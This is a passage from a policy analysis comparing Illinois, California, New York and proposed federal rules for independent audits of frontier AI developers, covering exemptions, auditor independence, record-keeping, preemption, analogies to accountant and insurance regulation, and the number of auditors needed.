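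The auditor could instead rely on an exemption in AB 1405, which doesn't affect audits required under any other statute that "becomes operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". Illinois's audit clause becomes operative on January 1, 2028. If the "effective dates" include January 1, 2029, when registration becomes compulsory, Illinois audits are exempt, apparently permanently. If the phrase refers only to January 1, 2027, when most California laws signed in 2026 take effect, they aren't exempt. Levi and colleagues write that the Illinois act as a whole also takes effect on January 1, 2027, so under that reading the audits wouldn't be exempt even if the act's date counted rather than the audit clause's.

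The plural "dates" supports the exemption, since the chapter's main duties begin in 2029. But a court might decide that "any other statute" means any other California statute. The agency could settle this by regulation. Until it does, an auditor working in San Francisco would be wise to register, since registration takes only a fee and some paperwork and a lawsuit would cost much more.

### One auditor and one report

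One auditor can meet both California's and Illinois's independence rules by following the stricter rule on each point. California is stricter about business ties, reviewing one's own work and using the client's recent employees. Illinois may be stricter about small shareholdings, because its ban on financial interests has no exception for trivial ones.

The two states' rules on records are harder to reconcile. A registered auditor in California must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years, but Illinois allows a developer to forbid its auditor from keeping anything. The developer can agree by contract not to use that power, but the auditor then needs its client's permission to obey California law. The developer and auditor might instead agree to store the files in a sealed archive at the developer's offices and guarantee the auditor access for ten years, though it's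 doubtful that the auditor would then be "retaining" them. Illinois requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, but this requirement doesn't cover the evidence behind the report.

One report could also contain everything either state requires. The auditor would add to the Illinois report a section on the audit's limits, a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate, and a signed statement that the work followed AB 1405.

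However, the developer may prefer two reports. It must publish the Illinois report with redactions, so a combined report would make public the list of gaps in evidence and access that California requires. Under AB 1405 alone, only the developer receives that list. The developer could therefore order a separate California report to keep the gaps private without redacting or justifying anything. Illinois could prevent this by requiring the same list in its own report.

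### What the reuse clauses allow

SB 813 has a clause on reusing audits, but it applies only to the section on how auditors get and keep their designation as IVOs. In the text on GovBuddy, the clause directs the agency to minimize duplication "to the extent practicable", including by accepting audits prepared to satisfy "substantially similar requirements". California doesn't require developers to have an audit, so there is no California audit requirement that an Illinois report could satisfy.

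The clause might help the auditor instead. If its client agreed, a firm that had completed an Illinois audit could offer the report as evidence of its competence when applying for designation. The developer might benefit too if someone sued it in California, where courts can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813.

Illinois's interoperability section covers only federal rules. The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly directs the state agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet these conditions:

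- Their incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to Illinois's, or stricter, even if the reports don't go to Illinois.
- They are intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways.
- They require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule must tell the agency. It then counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal rule, and breaking the federal rule becomes a violation of Illinois law. Illinois could therefore seek penalties even if the federal government did nothing.

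The condition on audits may be too demanding. Illinois's own audit leaves out the duty to report incidents, but a federal audit would have to cover it. A federal law that copied Illinois's audit clause word for word might therefore fail Illinois's test. A voluntary program would fail too, because it wouldn't require audits. This includes the voluntary assessment regime that the Trump administration promised in a June executive order. MLex (2026) reports criticism of the administration for keeping the details of that regime private.

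No clause lets Illinois accept an audit done for another state. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill also made its duties apply in addition to those under other laws. A developer that had passed a stricter audit in New York would still need one for Illinois, although the same auditors could do both at once.

### The case against separate state criteria

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) opposed SB 813 partly because companies develop and deploy AI across state and national borders. It wanted auditors to qualify under international standards that every jurisdiction could accept. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, but BSA objected that the agency could still depart from them without a clear test for when California needed its own standards. David London, who leads BSA's work with state governments, told MLex that a separate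 regime "adds fragmentation".

BSA also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice. If a court can consider a company's audit, other companies may buy one to protect themselves. BSA asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence, which seems a reasonable way to keep audits voluntary.

OpenAI belongs to BSA but backed both California bills, as did Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, would prefer a federal requirement with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He wrote that, until Congress acts, California could help establish a national system.

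BSA is right that a different application in each state would waste the time of the very few auditors in this field. It wants state criteria to conform to international ones, but that depends on a suitable international standard, and nobody has yet settled what a rigorous frontier audit involves. Until someone does, such a rule would mostly leave states waiting for a standard.

### States as a place to test designs

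In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues argue that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They think California's experience with SB 53 can give the federal government real-world evidence. Before signing Illinois's act, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois.

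Comparing states isn't a very good way to learn which laws improve safety itself, because the same few companies are subject to every state's law. If a developer protected its model weights better in 2029, nobody could tell whether Illinois's audits, New York's rules or a theft at a competitor had caused the change.

The states can learn much more about procedure. California will find out how many firms apply for designation and how many are any good. If New York passes its bill, readers could compare an auditor's summary with the developer's own summary of the same framework. Such comparisons will be easier because the states share most of their definitions.

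More states may soon adopt audit laws. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". She pointed to working groups and pilot programs in Virginia and Connecticut. Illinois has reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state, so a city such as Chicago can't add its own audit requirement.

### Pending bills in New York and California

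S. 10373, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would add to the RAISE Act a yearly check of whether each large developer has followed its framework. The auditor, which the bill calls a verifier, would also have to report where the framework needs more clarity or detail, so it could criticize promises that are too vague to break. Its report would also have to cover whether the developer's redactions were allowed and whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk contradict the findings.

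The bill would also fill several gaps in Illinois's law. The verifier would publish its own summary within 60 days of finishing the report, and state officials could inspect the full report on request. The office that administers the RAISE Act would set the level of access and could bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time after they leave. The office would have to review its rules every year, taking account of changes in the market for verifiers.

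Under New York's bill, a developer could choose any verifier until 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, but the state would have to have accredited it. The accreditation rules are due only six months before this restriction begins. Europe's medical device certifiers took years to qualify under stricter rules. New York would need far fewer verifiers, but the bill has no grace period if none is accredited by then.

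The San Francisco developer could probably keep its auditor through the new year, because New York's restriction applies to hiring a verifier on or after January 1, 2029, while California's applies to conducting the audit. But the New York State Senate bill has no clause for accepting another state's audit. If the developer submitted the same report to New York and Illinois, New York's attorney general could read passages that the developer had redacted for the Illinois attorney general, which is another reason a developer might order two reports.

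If the bill isn't law when the legislature's two-year term ends this month, Gounardes will have to introduce it again.

California may go further with the proposed Assure Act, which would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (December 7, 2026). State officials could also stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

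A yearly Illinois audit wouldn't replace resident auditors, who work inside a company. Keeping five resident auditors at each of eight developers all year would take 40 people, compared with an estimated 27 for all the Illinois audits. Legislators could reduce the burden by letting the Illinois auditor use the resident auditors' records after checking a sample of them.

### Federal bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft would also require audits twice a year by government-licensed IVOs (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*).

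If such a freeze had begun in July 2027, it would have lasted until July 2030, past the first two years of Illinois audits. The market for auditors could still have grown, because developers would have needed two federal audits a year instead of one state audit.

Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

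In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency and third-party audits from frontier developers. It would preempt state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting.

That wording could affect each state differently. Illinois's audit duty falls on developers, so it would probably be preempted, unless a court took "new" to mean only laws passed after the federal one. New York's bill would be even more likely to be preempted. Both California laws might survive, because AB 1405 regulates auditors and SB 813 expressly avoids requiring developers to have an audit. California would then register and designate auditors who did federal work.

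The FRONTIER Act hadn't advanced by September, according to MLex. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork after the November midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible. Democrats will control both chambers from January, though President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

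### Federal action without Congress

The Trump administration has also tried to restrain state AI laws without new legislation. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move toward preemption since then.

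The group is right that a president can't repeal a state law by order. Congress can override state law, and an agency can do so only with power from Congress. But the Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, for example as an unconstitutional burden on trade between states. That argument may be hard to win against Illinois. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though it affected pork from other states. Illinois's audit rule likewise applies to developers wherever they are based and doesn't favor local ones.

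A developer therefore can't safely assume that the federal government will cancel its first Illinois audit. It could limit the risk with a contract clause that lets it convert the work into a federal audit.

### How accountants work across state lines

States have already solved a version of this problem for accountants. Each state issues its own licenses, but an accountant licensed in one state can usually work in another without getting a second license, giving notice or paying a fee. In return, the accountant accepts the authority of the second state's disciplinary board, and the home state's board can also punish misconduct committed elsewhere.

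Such trust depends on similar qualifications. Accountants in every state take the same exam, and a model law has brought the states' education and experience requirements closer together. This system took about a century to develop. New York passed the first licensing law in 1896, and the uniform exam dates from 1917. The profession added cross-border practice to its model law in the 1990s, and California kept a notice and fee requirement for visiting accountants until 2013. The system also needs updating. When some states recently began to license accountants with fewer years of study, others had to rewrite their rules to let those accountants practice there.

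Under AB 1405, which builds on this system, an accountant licensed in Illinois who may practice in California under the cross-border rules can get the same partial exemption as a Californian accountant. METR and Transluce have no comparable license. The law may therefore encourage accounting firms to sign AI audits and hire specialists like these as subcontractors, even when the hardest judgments are technical.

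Copying the whole system for AI auditors would take too long, because they have no common exam or agreed training. States could more easily accept each other's approval of firms. If New York accredited an auditor after checking its staff and conflicts of interest, California could treat that as strong evidence when deciding whether to designate the same auditor.

### How insurance regulators rely on each other

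An insurer's home state usually examines its finances at least once every five years, and other states can accept the report instead of repeating the work. The model law allows this if the home state's insurance department is accredited or if an accredited department took part in the examination.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, runs the accreditation program. To be accredited, a state insurance department must have certain laws, enough qualified staff and sound examination methods, and an outside team reviews it in full every five years. The insurer pays for its examination, but the regulator chooses the examiner, which avoids the worst feature of the auditee-pays model.

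The states built this program under pressure from Congress, which considered taking over insurance regulation after several large insurers failed in the 1980s. The NAIC adopted its accreditation standards in 1989, and most states had qualified by the mid-1990s. Even New York lost its accreditation during that decade because its legislature hadn't passed some of the required laws.

Frontier AI has no home-state regulator that could play this role. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, which doesn't require audits or receive the reports. Illinois does require audits, but its officials see only redacted reports and have no duty to check the auditors. Another state would have little reason to rely on either state. New York would come closest if it passed its bill, because its officials would accredit verifiers and could read their full reports.

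### Possible outcomes

If every state accepted one audit, the eight developers in the earlier estimate would need about 27 full-time auditors. Completely separate audits for Illinois and New York would take 53 auditors. Adding two separate federal audits a year would bring the total to about 107, or roughly 70% of the estimated technical staff at the six specialist groups.

Separate audits on that scale are unlikely, because a developer would see no point in having two teams each count the people with access to its weights. It could hire one team and ask for several reports. If each developer's extra state requirements added 20% to the work, the total needed for the audits would rise from 27 people to 32. That seems the most likely result in 2028 and 2029 if Congress does nothing. The extra paperwork would be tolerable, though developers could use separate reports to keep awkward findings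 from the public or from officials in one state.

Mutual recognition, where every state accepts the same audit, would save the most work, but it could also let a developer look for the most lenient approval. The EU's medical device system had this weakness. A certificate from any approved body was valid throughout the EU, and the French maker of the faulty breast implants was certified by a German body. The EU kept mutual recognition even after that scandal. In Illinois, a developer can already pick a lenient auditor. Mutual recognition would make this problem worse if it allowed the same auditor to satisfy New York's requirements without New York's accreditation.

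A federal audit could end the duplication and might give auditors better access to classified information about threats. But Congress doesn't have to preempt state laws for this, at least in Illinois, where an equivalent federal audit could already count toward the state's requirement. Preemption would matter more if the federal audit were weaker than the state's, because it would remove the stronger audit. A three-year freeze would also stop states from correcting their audit rules just as the first reports appeared.

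Illinois could extend its interoperability section to other states' audits, on stricter terms than it now sets for federal audits. It could accept an audit if the other state had approved the auditor, had read the full report and could repeat part of the auditor's work. No state's current law meets all three conditions, and even New York's bill doesn't expressly let officials repeat an auditor's tests.
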